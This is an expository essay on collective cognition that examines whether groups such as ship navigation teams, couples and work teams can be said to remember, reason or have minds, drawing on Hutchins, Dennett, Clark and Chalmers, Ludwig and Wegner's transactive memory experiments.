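# Collective minds and the limits of cognitive description, from ship crews to AI systems

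## What is claimed when a group is said to think

Collective cognition is the study of groups as things that remember, pay attention, decide or solve problems. Its subjects include ship crews, ant colonies, companies, sports teams and married couples. The comparison of groups to individuals is old, and biologists have likened insect colonies to single organisms since at least 1920. Interest has grown quickly this century. Use of the term "collective intelligence" in Google's books corpus rose more than fivefold between 2000 and 2019, according to *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023).

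Researchers disagree about what it means to say that a group thinks. Some mean that information moves through the group in a useful way, and others mean that the group has something like a mind. Part of the trouble is that the same sentence can express either claim.

### Four claims in one sentence

A small theatre's stage crew works in two shifts, evening and morning. The evening shift notices that a lamp over the third row is failing and writes this on a whiteboard. A cleaner wipes the board, the morning shift does nothing, and the lamp goes out during the matinee. The manager complains that the team forgot about the lamp.

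She may mean only that the crew had a way to pass a fact from people who had gone home to people who had just arrived, and that it broke down. This is the processing claim, that the group stores, passes on or transforms information in a way that does a job such as remembering or deciding. The claim is plainly true of the crew.

The stronger, same-kind claim is that the process in the group is the same kind of thing as memory, attention or reasoning in one person. This looks false for the whiteboard. A person's memory of a faulty lamp fades, gets mixed up with memories of other lamps and comes back with a hint, whereas the note on the board stays unchanged until somebody wipes it off.

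Suppose the crew has no board. The workers pass jobs on by word of mouth, and their shared account of what needs doing fades, blends similar jobs together and comes back when somebody mentions the third row, in the same pattern that psychologists find in individuals. Somebody could then defend the same-kind claim, but it would not follow that the crew wants a working lamp. The workers want their wages, the manager wants a lit stage, and nobody and nothing else may want anything. The agency claim, that the group has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them, requires more than a memory, just as a person's memory is not itself an agent.

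Finally, if the crew had rules for voting on its aims, keeping its decisions consistent and sticking to them even where each member would have preferred something else, some philosophers would call it a group agent, meaning a group that has beliefs and intentions of its own in addition to those of its members. Even if they are right, that would not establish the experience claim, which is that the group is conscious, so that there is something it is like to be the group. Few people would believe that a stage crew is conscious, however good its rules.

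The four claims are in order of ambition, but a more ambitious claim can be true when a less ambitious one is false. For example, a company might pursue goals of its own even though its filing system did not resemble any person's memory. The agency claim would then hold and the same-kind claim would fail. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. This is easy to miss because, as the philosopher Wheeler notes, cognitive scientists standardly treat "mind" and "cognition" as interchangeable. Someone who shows that a group processes information, and calls this cognition, can seem to have shown that the group has a mind.

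### Functions, materials and levels

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. This leaves room for group minds, which would be impossible if a mind required a particular kind of tissue. An alarm clock is a simple example of something that can be understood by what it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can predict when a clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips. Similarly, if memory is anything that takes in information, keeps it and uses it in later action, then its working parts could be clerks as well as nerve cells.

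Functionalism makes group minds possible but does not show that any exist. Whether a group qualifies depends heavily on how finely the role is defined. If memory is whatever keeps information for later use, the whiteboard has memory. If memory must also fade, become confused and respond to hints, the whiteboard does not have it, but the talkative crew still might. If recall must also match the exact timing of a healthy adult's, some human beings do not have memory either. Functionalism has no rule for choosing how finely to define a role, and many disagreements over the same-kind claim are really about that choice.

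The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis that can help sort such likenesses. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that we can't understand perception by studying only neurons, just as we can't understand flight by studying only feathers. The computational level describes what problem a system solves. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and the steps by which it transforms it. The implementation level describes the physical material that carries out those steps. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four levels. Social scientists were slow to adopt the scheme, which is partly why *Levels of Analysis in Computational Social Science* offers a version for social systems.

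Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, apply the three levels to homing pigeons. A lone bird picks a direction by combining what it senses with remembered landmarks. A flock has the same problem of getting home, but its algorithm includes steps that a lone bird doesn't need. The flock averages the birds' preferred directions when they differ a little, and follows a leader or splits when they differ a lot. If each of *n* birds errs independently with variance σ², the average of their choices has variance σ²/*n*, so nine birds together have a third of the typical error of one. The implementation also differs, since the flock has several brains with signals passing between them.

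"The flock found its way home" therefore describes the flock and a pigeon as solving the same problem, which is a claim at the computational level. It leaves open how each solves the problem (the algorithmic level) and what physically carries out the process (the implementational level). Solving the same problem doesn't show that they think in the same way, because they may solve it by different methods. Most of the evidence for or against the claim that they do the same kind of thinking has to come from the algorithmic level.

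### Predicting a group as if it had a mind

The agency claim has a different basis, which does not require looking inside the system. It rests on a method of prediction that Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to further its goals based on its beliefs. People do this with groups every day, as when they predict that a union will turn down an offer because it wants shorter hours and thinks the employer cannot afford a strike.

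Dennett concludes from the success of the intentional stance that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls such a system an intentional system "whatever its innards". It need not resemble other believers in its inner workings, and it need not be conscious. In a passage reproduced in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he holds that some computers are intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious. Anyone who accepts this can accept the agency claim about a group while rejecting both the same-kind claim and the experience claim.

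Belief may well seem too easy to attribute here, and Dennett himself raises this objection with the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It stays put, as predicted. But the lectern does not count as a believer, because the prediction was worthless, since everybody already knew that it would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

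Dennett's thermostat is a less silly case. One can credit it with half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but the same device with different connections would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to heat. He then imagines giving it an eye to see shivering occupants, an ear to hear complaints, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other places where it could work and makes it more natural to think that its states are about this room. On this account belief comes in degrees, and a group with one simple response to one simple signal would be near the bottom of the scale.

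The intentional stance is harder to justify for groups than for thermostats, because a group's parts are people or animals, whose behavior the stance already predicts well. Dennett defends the stance against physical prediction by imagining Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because a broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with any of countless different movements of finger and voice, and the market would have gone on in the same way. For a group, the alternative to "the union wants shorter hours" is a forecast built from what each member wants and believes, which is much harder to improve on than a prediction from physics. To improve on it, the group description has to capture something that a list of the members' attitudes leaves out.

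Perhaps a union thinks as a group when its position on overtime outlasts everyone who voted for it. An individualist would reply that the new members have simply read the rule book. Goldstone and Gureckis (2009), in *Collective Behavior*, consider this kind of reply, that people respond only to the information in front of them, some of which refers to organisations. They find it unproductive, partly because individuals have parts too, and hardly anyone insists on explaining all behaviour neuron by neuron. That seems a fair defence of studying groups at the level of the group, but it doesn't guarantee that the group description will predict anything extra in a particular case. For the union, nobody can tell without trying both descriptions.

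### Otto's notebook

Another argument for group minds starts with a single person who uses a notebook. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers proposed what later writers call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened in the head.

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape through 90 degrees on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time needed to choose the button. Turning it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players also rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit, which saves them from having to rotate the shapes mentally.

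The better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto hears of it, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Most people would grant that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat Otto differently, since his notebook entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. A Twin Otto, identical to Otto inside his body but with 51st Street in his notebook, would walk to 51st Street, and they conclude that his belief differs from Otto's.

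"The Extended Mind" sets conditions for counting the entries in Otto's notebook among his beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically trusts what he finds there, so a book consulted once would not qualify. He also consciously accepted the information at some earlier time and wrote it down for that reason, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

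Gertler, another philosopher, separates the argument's claim that processing outside the brain can belong to a person's mind from its claim, which she regards as more contentious, that particular beliefs can be located outside the brain. The second claim depends on how widely one uses the word "belief", as Clark and Chalmers acknowledge. They recommend a wider use, without claiming that it is standard, because they think it picks out a more unified kind of thing and gives simpler explanations. A critic can also use the parity principle to argue the opposite. If one is sure that looking something up is not remembering, then a process in the head that worked in exactly the same way would not be remembering either. The principle requires treating the two cases alike, but does not settle which judgment to revise.

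Goldstone and Gureckis quote the philosopher Georg Theiner, who puts a group in the place of the notebook and argues that if the group functions as a process we would accept as cognitive in the head, then it is performing a cognitive process. This argument inherits any problems with the original, including the unsettled question of grain. It also shifts the claim from individuals to groups. Clark and Chalmers suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could play the notebook's part for the other. The belief would still belong to one person, whose mind would now include part of someone else. They do not argue that the couple itself believes anything. Nor do they extend experience beyond the head, and they allow that it may depend wholly on what is inside.

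### Being collective and being intelligent

Memory is probably necessary for intelligence, since a creature that kept nothing from one moment to the next could not learn, plan or follow a route. But having a memory does not make something intelligent. A whiteboard keeps information, and so, in a way, does a footpath, since it preserves the choices of earlier walkers and steers later ones. A group with a memory function therefore has one thing that an intelligent group would need, but it may have no more than a whiteboard has.

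Groups have a second gap, between having a resource and using it. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the possible states of a flock as the product of the possible states of its birds, multiplied by the number of ways the birds can be arranged. Three birds with ten states each give a thousand combinations before counting arrangements. The flock's potential capacity is therefore enormous, but using it is difficult because one bird's brain cannot work directly on what another bird remembers, signalling takes time and energy, and members with other interests may hold back their share. Similarly, if each member of a committee of nine knows a different relevant fact and nobody speaks, the committee holds all nine facts but cannot combine them to make a decision.

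Falandays and colleagues take the broadest view of where intelligence is found. They set four requirements for collective intelligence: a group of individuals, a mechanism by which they interact, self-organisation as a result, and behaviour that is adaptive for the group. They find this pattern in cells, insect swarms, small human groups, cultures and biological evolution itself. The brain is the decisive case, because most people would look there for intelligence that is not collective. They stress that young brains overproduce neurons and prune them through competition, and that brain regions form and dissolve temporary partnerships without a central executive to assemble them. They also cite an experiment in which cultured cortical cells, connected to the video game Pong, improved after as little as five minutes of training. They ask what the term "individual intelligence" would still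 describe if even the brain works like this.

The natural objection is that words like "intelligence" and "cognition" then lose their use. Calling the locust swarm, the market, the scientist and the evolution of the species all intelligent tells us very little about any of them, which was also the problem with the lectern. Falandays and colleagues can reply that their fourth requirement does exclude things, since a crowd crushing itself at an exit is not behaving adaptively. They also describe their thesis as pragmatic and not metaphysical, concede that "intelligence" has no agreed definition, and deny that all these systems are the same. They list differences such as how strongly the parts depend on one another and how fast information travels between them.

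Those concessions seem right, and the remaining thesis is useful but fairly modest. It gives people who study brains and people who study swarms reason to borrow one another's models, but it supports group minds much less than the title suggests. Even if every intelligent thing is a collective, it does not follow that collectives in general are intelligent, and the differences listed in the paper could easily be the ones that matter for agency or experience.

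### Three questions for any case

The first test of a group description is whether it predicts anything that a description of the members does not. This is the test applied to the lectern, but the alternative description here is harder to improve on. The description of the members should include what they know about each other and about the group's rules, or the comparison will unfairly favor the group description.

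The next question is how closely the group resembles an individual mind. A group may solve the same problem as a person using different steps, or only some of the same ones. In the case of memory, one can test whether the group's recall fades, suffers from interference or responds to hints. Simply calling it memory, without reporting which of these effects were found, leaves the extent of the resemblance unclear.

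The last question, which thing has the mental property, can stay open even when all the behaviour is known. Clark and Chalmers quote a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one and recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. One can hold that Nell knew the names and told her husband, that he knew them with Nell as his notebook, or that the couple knew them. Students of distributed cognition, who treat a task as the joint work of several people and their instruments, would want to include the name badges too. Goldstone and Gureckis offer a partial test, on which people form a unit to the degree that they are densely connected with one another and sparsely connected with outsiders. They allow that each member can be a unit too. By that test the Woodens were very likely a unit. But the test measures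 how information flows, so passing it doesn't establish that the couple, as well as its members, knew the names.

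## How a ship's navigation team computes a position

On the open sea, one person can usually keep track of a naval ship's position. When the ship enters or leaves port, the calculations may be too much for one person, so a team takes over, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. Because a single person and a group do the same job on the same ship, navigation is a convenient case for asking whether groups think.

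Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, first watched a navigation team at work on a US Navy ship in November 1980. When he began studying navigation a few years later, he meant to write about the thinking of individual sailors, but after his first period at sea he decided that the thinking was spread across the team. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole team as a system that computes. Hutchins calls it computation when a representation, such as the direction of a lighthouse, passes from one medium to another and changes form on the way. The media can be brains, voices, paper or brass instruments, so he can describe what happens inside and outside people's heads in the same terms.

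### One fix, step by step

Navigators "fix" a ship's position by working out where it is from the directions of objects marked on the chart. Hutchins's main example is a helicopter transport ship, which he calls the *Palau*, entering San Diego harbour. According to *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a team of up to ten people usually produces a new fix every three minutes, and no one in the team is aware of everything happening.

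Suppose the ship is heading northwest. A lighthouse stands 2,000 yards due north of it and a water tower 2,000 yards due east. The end of a pier is 1,500 yards west and 1,500 yards south of the ship. The crew do not know these distances, but all three landmarks are on their chart. A few minutes ago, they estimated where the ship would be by now and chose these three because their directions from that position would differ widely.

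At an announced moment, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look at the landmarks through alidades, which are sights linked to the ship's gyrocompass. Each alidade has a scale that shows a landmark's bearing in degrees clockwise from north. The sailor on the right reads 000 for the lighthouse and 090 for the tower, and the one on the left reads 225 for the pier. Each reading turns a direction in the world into a three-digit number, which the sailor speaks over an intercom to a recorder. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.

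The plotter turns the numbers back into directions using a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm. He sets the arm to 225, lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the pier and the base lines up with the chart's north, and draws a pencil line. The ship must be somewhere on that line. He does the same for the other two bearings, and the ship is where the lines cross. The three lines hardly ever meet at a point. They form a small triangle, and the navigators' anxiety grows with its size, according to Hutchins in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*.

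Two lines are enough to give a position, and the third is a check. If the recorder hears "235" when the sailor said "225", the line from the pier misses the ship, and the three lines enclose a triangle with two sides of about 450 and 640 yards, which is too large to overlook. If the plotter had used only the lighthouse and the pier, the lines would have crossed about 450 yards south of the ship, and nothing in the drawing would have looked wrong.

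The crew can also work out the ship's speed from the distance between two fixes. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes is making 15 knots, because one knot is about 100 yards every three minutes. For less convenient figures, such as 4,000 yards in seven minutes, navigators lay a straight edge across a printed diagram with scales for distance, time and speed, and read off the speed. Hutchins uses this example in *Cognition, Distributed* to distinguish the skill a tool requires from the calculation someone achieves with it. By lining up an edge and reading a scale, the sailor completes a division that he may not be able to do in his head. If we saw only the answers, we might wrongly conclude that he had done the arithmetic himself.

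In the same article, Hutchins describes cognitive processes in general as passing on and transforming representations. The fix is cognitive by that definition, and the processing claim is plainly true of the team. The disagreement is over whether any stronger claim is also true of it.

### Catching mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them on audio or video tape. They found that the teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate but detected and corrected virtually all of them themselves, so someone who saw only the finished position fixes would not have suspected how many errors there had been.

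Navigation teams catch errors partly because of the way sailors are promoted. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting, so their careers follow the same path as the information. The person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it, and so has a good idea of what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins say that nobody seems to have planned this. Sailors also listen to each other's work, and some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and watches for mistakes. An evaluator helps catch more of the errors that others make, but the team loses someone who could have been doing the work, possibly with fewer errors.

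Members of the team also think about the same number in different ways. A sailor at the alidade can report three digits without considering the direction they represent, even though he knows what they are for. The plotter must turn them into a direction on the chart, where an absurd bearing is obvious. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing the bearing takers the full 360 degrees instead of a partial scale, so that they would think about directions too and catch more of their own mistakes.

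Other errors are caught because somebody happens to be watching. At noon on one ship directly west of its harbour, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor who was watching pointed out that the ship would not get back from there in time. If the ship was already one hour out, it should have gone west for only another hour and a half, leaving two and a half hours for the return. The novice's plan would have brought it home at 1900. His colleague could see that he had solved a more familiar problem, how far a ship can go in a given time.

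### The missing term

While one ship was entering a narrow channel, its main gyrocompass failed. The crew could no longer read a landmark's true bearing directly and had to calculate it by the formula

TB = C + D + V + RB.

TB is the true bearing, C is the heading shown on the magnetic compass, and RB is the landmark's bearing relative to the ship's bow. V (variation) corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north at the ship's location, and D (deviation) corrects for the effect of the ship's metal on the compass.

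In the invented example, the magnetic compass reads 300, the variation is 12 and the deviation is 3. The lighthouse is 45 degrees to the right of the bow, so its true bearing is 300 + 3 + 12 + 45 = 360, or 000. Somebody who forgets the deviation gets 357. The same mistake makes the other two bearings 087 and 222, which are also three degrees too small. The lines then form a triangle with sides of roughly 370, 370 and 520 yards, although everyone has read and copied every number correctly.

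The real crew made this mistake for 38 lines of position. They tried different ways of doing the sum without noticing that it lacked a term. Then they discovered the deviation, rearranged the work to include it and gradually began to plot accurate fixes again. They seem to have reached the new arrangement through a fairly chaotic search, without anyone designing it.

Hutchins admits that his book did not explain how the crew made the discovery. He had treated the episode as a series of calculations, and nothing in them suggested that the crew were getting close. He later went back to his video recordings and looked at the plotter's hands. The plotter had an unacceptably large triangle. He laid the hoey along one line and nudged it slightly clockwise, which would have made the triangle smaller, and then did the same with a second line. As he moved the arm to check the third, he could apparently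 see that this line also needed a clockwise turn, and that clockwise on the scale meant a larger number. If all three bearings needed a small addition, perhaps the formula was missing something. Hutchins says this last step can't be observed, but he thinks ordinary association of ideas could account for it.

This explanation seems plausible, but it makes the episode weaker evidence for a group mind. Although the team produced the bad triangle, one man with a protractor probably had the insight that solved the problem.

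Field recordings are good evidence of what passed between people and in what order. They also preserve mistakes that never reach the final chart, which a laboratory study of single sailors would miss. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody sent a second crew, whose members had never done each other's jobs, through the same channel, so the case for overlapping experience rests on seeing it work and on a good explanation of why it should. The recordings also don't show what the plotter was thinking, and the count of errors leaves out any mistake that neither the crew nor the researchers noticed.

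### Would we call it thinking in one head?

The best-known argument for going further is in Theiner, Allen and Goldstone's *Recognizing group cognition* (2010). They ask whether groups have abilities that everyone already regards as cognitive, such as remembering and solving problems, rather than trying to define cognition. Their test is the parity argument about Otto's notebook, with the group's process in place of the notebook.

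They support this with experiments in which a group's ability depended on how it was organised. In one, each person in a network had to pick a colour that none of their neighbours had picked. Groups usually succeeded, and they were quicker when people could see only their immediate neighbours. That would be odd if the group's ability were just the sum of its members' abilities, since more information ought to help each of them. (Hutchins found something similar in computer simulations of communicating groups, where more communication was not always better.)

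In another experiment, 106 people in 18 groups played a guessing game. Each member chose a number from 0 to 50, and the group's total had to match a hidden number between 51 and 100. In one version, the players learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If everyone corrects at once, the total is likely to overshoot. Over repeated games, some players began to react strongly while others kept their numbers the same, and the groups improved.

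Theiner and colleagues conclude that groups have cognitive abilities beyond the simple sum of their members' abilities. They add that anyone who rules this out in advance needs to explain why cognition should be limited to individuals.

The ship looks like a good case for collective minds. If one person took three bearings, worked out where they crossed, noticed that one was suspect and corrected it, we would call it reasoning. The team does all of this, so by the parity test it reasons.

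### Several agents and one piano

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig argues that the examples of distributed cognition do not show that any existing group has a mind. He accepts that groups solve problems their members could not solve alone and that a group could in principle have a mind, and he does not reject functionalism.

He compares solving a problem with lifting a piano. If one person lifted a piano, that person would be the agent of the lifting. When four people lift it, each of them is an agent of the same event, and we do not conclude that there is a fifth agent. This is true even though none of them could have lifted it alone.

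Ludwig puts the point in logical notation, which also works for the ship. Let *e* be an event, let *x* be any member of the team, and let "fix(*e*)" mean only that in this event the ship's position gets onto the chart. "We fixed the position" may seem to mean

∃*e* [agent(*e*, the team) and fix(*e*)],

which says that there was an event of which the team itself was the agent. On Ludwig's analysis it means

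∃*e* ∀*x* [agent(*e*, *x*) and fix(*e*)],

which says that there was one event of which every member was an agent. If the two symbols at the front change places, the sentence says that each member fixed the position separately, as candidates might in a navigation exam. Neither of Ludwig's readings mentions an agent other than the sailors. For the group to have solved the problem intentionally, its members must also intend to do it together under a shared plan, and the sailors satisfy this too, since even the bearing takers know what their numbers are for.

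He then argues that the parity test fails however we read it. If it requires only that the group and the individual get the same outputs from the same inputs, a printed table listing a position for every possible set of bearings would pass, even though it would not be reasoning. If the steps in between must match as well, we need to know whether a process with those steps is cognitive, and imagining it inside a head does not help us find out.

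I think the ship causes some trouble for this dilemma, because Hutchins describes the steps in between in enough detail to compare them with a lone navigator's. A lone navigator on the open sea can also read a bearing, note it down, set the hoey and draw a line. The team does much the same, but uses speech where one person could rely on memory. Hutchins argues that all known technical forms of navigation, including the Micronesian method of tracking islands against the stars, solve the same problem at Marr's computational level, but the steps differ a lot. The team and the lone navigator match more closely because their steps are similar too.

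The same-kind claim therefore has some merit, because the team resembles a person using a chart and a protractor. But this resemblance does not show that anything in the team works like memory or reasoning inside a head, and it does not answer Ludwig's main point. A lone navigator's pencil work is reasoning because he wants to know where the ship is and understands what the lines mean. In the team, it is the individual sailors who have this desire and understanding. Ludwig counts a state as cognitive only if it represents something without depending on an outside interpreter, and the "225" in the log is about a pier only because sailors read it that way.

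A supporter of group cognition could answer that some facts about the team are not facts about any one sailor. For example, the match between promotion and the flow of information helps to explain why so few errors survive. Ludwig can grant this, because a useful fact about how a group is organised need not be a fact about what the group thinks. He argues similarly about walkers whose footsteps gradually wear an efficient network of paths across a lawn, which Theiner and colleagues count as group problem solving. Ludwig says that if nobody was trying to find an efficient network, nobody solved the problem of finding one, just as a man who trips over buried treasure has not solved the problem of his mortgage. By that standard, the Navy's promotion system is good at catching errors, but the team and the Navy need not have worked out how to catch them.

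The claim that the team is an agent has less support, because I can't find anything in the routine fix that requires the team to have a belief or goal of its own. If we say the team believes that the ship is off the pier, we can predict that the officer steering the ship will get a warning. We can predict the same thing by saying that the plotter believes this and will tell the officer, which is hardly more complicated.

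### Coupled parts and a process without a knower

In *The Dynamics of Group Cognition* (2016), Orestis Palermos argues, without relying on the parity test, that a group whose members continually affect one another is a system in its own right. He gives two arguments from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. The first is that such feedback produces properties that belong only to the whole. The second is that we cannot properly separate one member's contribution from another's, because what each member does is partly a response to the effects of their own earlier actions on the others. If so, an explanation that treats the members as separate units with inputs from outside will leave something out.

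A routine fix is not an especially good example of this, because most of the information goes one way, from the sight to the log to the chart. Each fix does help the crew choose landmarks for the next one, which creates a slower loop, and information goes back and forth much more when somebody queries a bearing or the compass fails. Palermos's argument therefore applies better to the crisis than to the routine. An opponent could still say that what each sailor did and heard from moment to moment explains the crew's behaviour in the crisis, however tedious the explanation would be.

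Even if Palermos is right that some groups are irreducible systems, those groups may not be thinkers. Ludwig mentions two people using a two-man saw. Each person's stroke depends on the other's last stroke, and the cutting is not the sum of two separate performances, but nobody supposes that the pair has a belief about the log in addition to each sawyer's own beliefs. Mutual dependence can show that a group is one system, but we would need something else to show that it represents the world or wants anything.

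The philosopher of science Ronald Giere takes a middle position in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007). He accepts Hutchins's way of describing cognitive work, applies it to scientific research as well, and says that the process really is spread over people and instruments. But he thinks it is a mistake to say that the whole system knows the result, let alone that it has a mind or is conscious. On the ship, the sailors, alidades, hoey and chart compute the position together, and the plotter and the navigator know where the ship is.

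Ludwig might say that this is only a generous use of the word "cognitive", and he does object to calling something group cognition when people are merely contributing to a joint task. But Giere's usage is practical because it leads researchers to include the chart, the intercom and the order of promotion when they explain why a fix is right or wrong. It also avoids crediting the team with beliefs that add nothing to the explanation.

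Ludwig's view is easy to accept for the ship partly because the routine is designed to give somebody on the bridge the ship's position. If each member held only part of the result and nobody put the parts together, it would be harder to say who knew it. Ludwig thinks the representation would then be spread over the members, as the design of a house can be spread over separate blueprints for each floor, and that no further mind would hold the whole.

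## Couples and teams that remember by knowing who knows what

Many couples divide up what they remember. One partner knows when the car needs its next service, the other knows the children's shoe sizes, and each can go for years without learning what the other knows. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that such a couple has a memory system of its own, which he called transactive memory. It consists of both what each partner knows and what each knows about the other's knowledge. He developed the idea from early theories of the group mind.

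### A directory in each head

*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares the partners in a couple to two computers. Some computers share a single memory bank, which people can't do because their brains are not connected. But computers with separate memories can still share what they hold if each has a directory, a short record of what the others store. A person's directory might have the entry "she knows about the boiler" without containing any facts about the boiler.

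Partners use the directory both when they learn something and when they need it later. When a new fact comes up, the partner who normally deals with that topic pays attention to it and the other doesn't. If the other partner needs the fact later, they can use the directory to work out whom to ask. Strangers have only a crude directory, based on guesses from things like age and sex. Partners improve theirs by agreeing who will do what, noticing who is better at something, and remembering who had access to the information, such as which of them took the phone call about Saturday's party.

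Suppose Rosa, Martin and Ines run a village choir, which requires knowing 90 facts, 30 each about music, money and the building. If they divide up the topics, each has to learn 30 facts instead of 90, plus two directory entries for who knows the other topics. With only three people, they could manage without the directory by asking around. In a company of 300 without a directory, an employee looking for the one colleague who knew something would have to ask 150 people on average.

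Now Martin, who looked after the money, moves abroad and stops answering messages. The choir loses his 30 facts, including the password for the bank account. It also loses access to some facts that he never knew. Martin knew that the previous treasurer, Mrs Hall, had kept the insurance policy. She still has it and would gladly hand it over, but Rosa and Ines don't know to ask her. Their own directories are also out of date. When the insurer writes to the choir, Rosa leaves the letter in Martin's tray, because that's where letters about money went for years. Wegner and colleagues expect similar trouble when a couple separates, since each person becomes the only expert on topics that the other used to handle.

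### Couples against strangers

To test the theory, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples on a university campus who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired the other participants with someone of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences without talking, four to a card, with 30 seconds per card. Every sentence had an underlined word or phrase from one of seven categories, such as science, food or television. The experimenters told each pair to remember these items jointly. In some pairs, they also assigned one partner to be the expert on certain categories and the other to be the expert on the rest.

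After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners went to separate places and wrote down everything they could remember. An item counted towards the pair's score if either partner wrote it down. The average scores were as follows.

| | With own partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| No categories assigned | 31.40 | 27.64 |
| Categories assigned | 23.75 | 30.14 |

(The article gives slightly different averages for the strangers in one place, but these are the ones that fit its other statistics.)

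Without assigned categories, couples remembered about four more items than strangers. Wegner and colleagues admit that this difference is not very robust, and it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Assigning categories had a much clearer effect. Couples remembered nearly eight fewer items with assigned categories than without them, while strangers' scores did not change significantly. Wegner and colleagues conclude that the couples already had an unspoken scheme and that the assigned one interfered with it. In support of this, partners agreed on which of them was the expert in 5.5 of the seven categories on average, compared with 4.0 for strangers. The couples did just as well as the strangers on the jigsaw, so the instructions probably did not just upset them.

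Couples did significantly worse than strangers only where the old and new plans agreed, that is, where the experimenters had given someone a topic that was already theirs. People in couples recalled 17 per cent of these items, and people paired with strangers recalled 28 per cent. This fits poorly with the explanation that the two plans conflicted, because couples should then have had the most trouble where the plans disagreed. Wegner and colleagues suggest that pointing out a habit may disrupt it, as analysing a tennis stroke can spoil it. They had not predicted the result, and it comes from only 21 pairs, so it could easily be due to chance.

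The partners also showed little sign of dividing the list between them. People in couples with no assigned categories recalled 18.90 items each, or 37.80 for the two, but the pair's score was only 31.40, so both partners must have recalled about 6.4 of the same items. For strangers, the overlap was 2 × 16.31 − 27.64, or about 5. These duplicates make up 20 per cent of the couples' score and 18 per cent of the strangers', so the couples did better because each person remembered more, not because they avoided duplication. Perhaps people attend more closely to their own topics when they trust a partner with the rest, but that is a claim about individual memory. Wegner and colleagues also found that assigning categories changed how much each person remembered rather than how the two memories combined.

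The partners in this experiment could not ask each other anything, so it tests how people learn when they expect to share the remembering, but not the part of the theory in which one person retrieves a fact from another.

### Teams that trained together

Wegner originally had long-standing, intimate groups in mind, including couples, families and friends. As *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* recounts, the theory later spread to research on organisations, and some models of team intelligence now treat transactive memory as one of three components, alongside attention and reasoning.

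In one experiment, researchers taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone worked in a group of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained together stayed together, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. Researchers rated videotapes of such groups for three signs of transactive memory: specialising in different parts of the job, working together smoothly, and trusting one another's knowledge.

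Training together seems to do more than make people like each other and try harder. When the researchers gave some groups that had trained apart a team-building exercise, these groups still did worse than those that had trained together. In a later experiment, members received written feedback ranking one another's skills before they had ever worked together, and this also improved their performance. These groups had a directory of who knew what but no shared history, which is good evidence that the directory accounts for much of the benefit. The result also makes transactive memory seem less mysterious, since a manager could produce much the same benefit by handing out a list of each member's skills.

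Lewis and Herndon (2011) regard research of this kind as compelling evidence that group cognition affects how well groups perform. Their view is reasonable if "group cognition" means an organised division of knowledge, which makes it a form of the processing claim. Ludwig could accept all the results and still say that only the individual members remember.

### Talking and pooling

The radio experiment compared one kind of group with another. Psychologists who study people recalling things together usually make a tougher comparison, between a group and the same number of people working alone. They combine the lists from the people who worked alone and count each item once, even if several people wrote it down.

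Suppose three people study 30 words, and each of them has a 40 per cent chance of recalling any given word. Each will recall 12 on average. If their memories are independent, the chance that all three miss a word is 0.6³, so the expected number of different words on their lists is

30 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 23.5.

People tend to remember the same easy words, so the total is usually lower than the formula predicts, and researchers count the words on real lists instead. Suppose the three lists contain 21 different words. Another three people, with equally good memories, recall the words aloud together and produce 17. That is more than any one of them would have recalled alone, which may be why remembering together feels helpful, but it is four fewer than the three people who worked separately.

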